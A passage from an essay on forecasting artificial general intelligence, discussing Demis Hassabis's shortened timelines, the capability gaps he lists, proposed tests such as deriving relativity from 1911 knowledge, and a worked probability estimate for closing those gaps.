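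Hassabis has quickly shortened his forecast for AGI. In December 2025 he reportedly thought it was five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. Ten months later he said two to three years. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Free Press Journal, 2026) warns that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. Tom's Guide reports that he admitted using urgent language partly to make governments and the public take AI seriously. Herbert Simon's ten-year deadline for chess may have served a similar purpose, so such dates need separate support from the state of the components.

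### Three questions for a forecast

Anyone judging such a forecast can start with the gaps it lists, because a forecast that gives only a date can't be checked until that date arrives. In April, Hassabis named four gaps: memory, reasoning, consistency and continual learning. The first three resemble the items on Crookes's list, because present systems have each of them to some degree and need better versions. Continual learning is further behind, since a method that works in small networks may not work in the largest. Research judgement, the gap Anthropic named, lies somewhere between these.

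Each gap should also have a test that would show it had closed. Hassabis suggests asking whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1901 could reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). The Free Press Journal describes another version, in which an AI with the knowledge of 1911 must derive general relativity. Patel would give the AI only the knowledge of 1700.

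These tests differ greatly in difficulty. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration, and mathematicians had described curved spaces for more than fifty years, but nobody had any of this in 1700. An AI that failed Patel's version could still be as capable as any human scientist, since people needed two centuries of intermediate steps. A useful test would specify the starting knowledge, the result and the amount of help allowed. The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 shows why the amount of help matters.

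The hardest question is how much to allow for unknown gaps. Suppose each of Hassabis's four gaps has an 80% chance of closing within three years, and there is a 70% chance that nothing else essential is missing. If the four are independent, the chance of human-level AI in that time is 0.8⁴ × 0.7, or about 29%. If a single advance would close all four, it is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Having several possible routes also raises the chance. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists larger models, new paradigms, better coordination between AI agents and self-improvement as routes from AGI to superintelligence, and any of these might also close a gap on the way to AGI.

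The 70% is a guess and may be too high, since the forecasters of the pocket telephone, television and the aeroplane all missed something essential. Some gaps took decades to fill, as the lack of a transistor did, while others had a ready remedy, such as the spare tubes at Hanford. An unforeseen gap in AI might need only a change to software, which AI could help to write. It might instead need years of records of how people do their jobs, or new power stations, which would take much longer.
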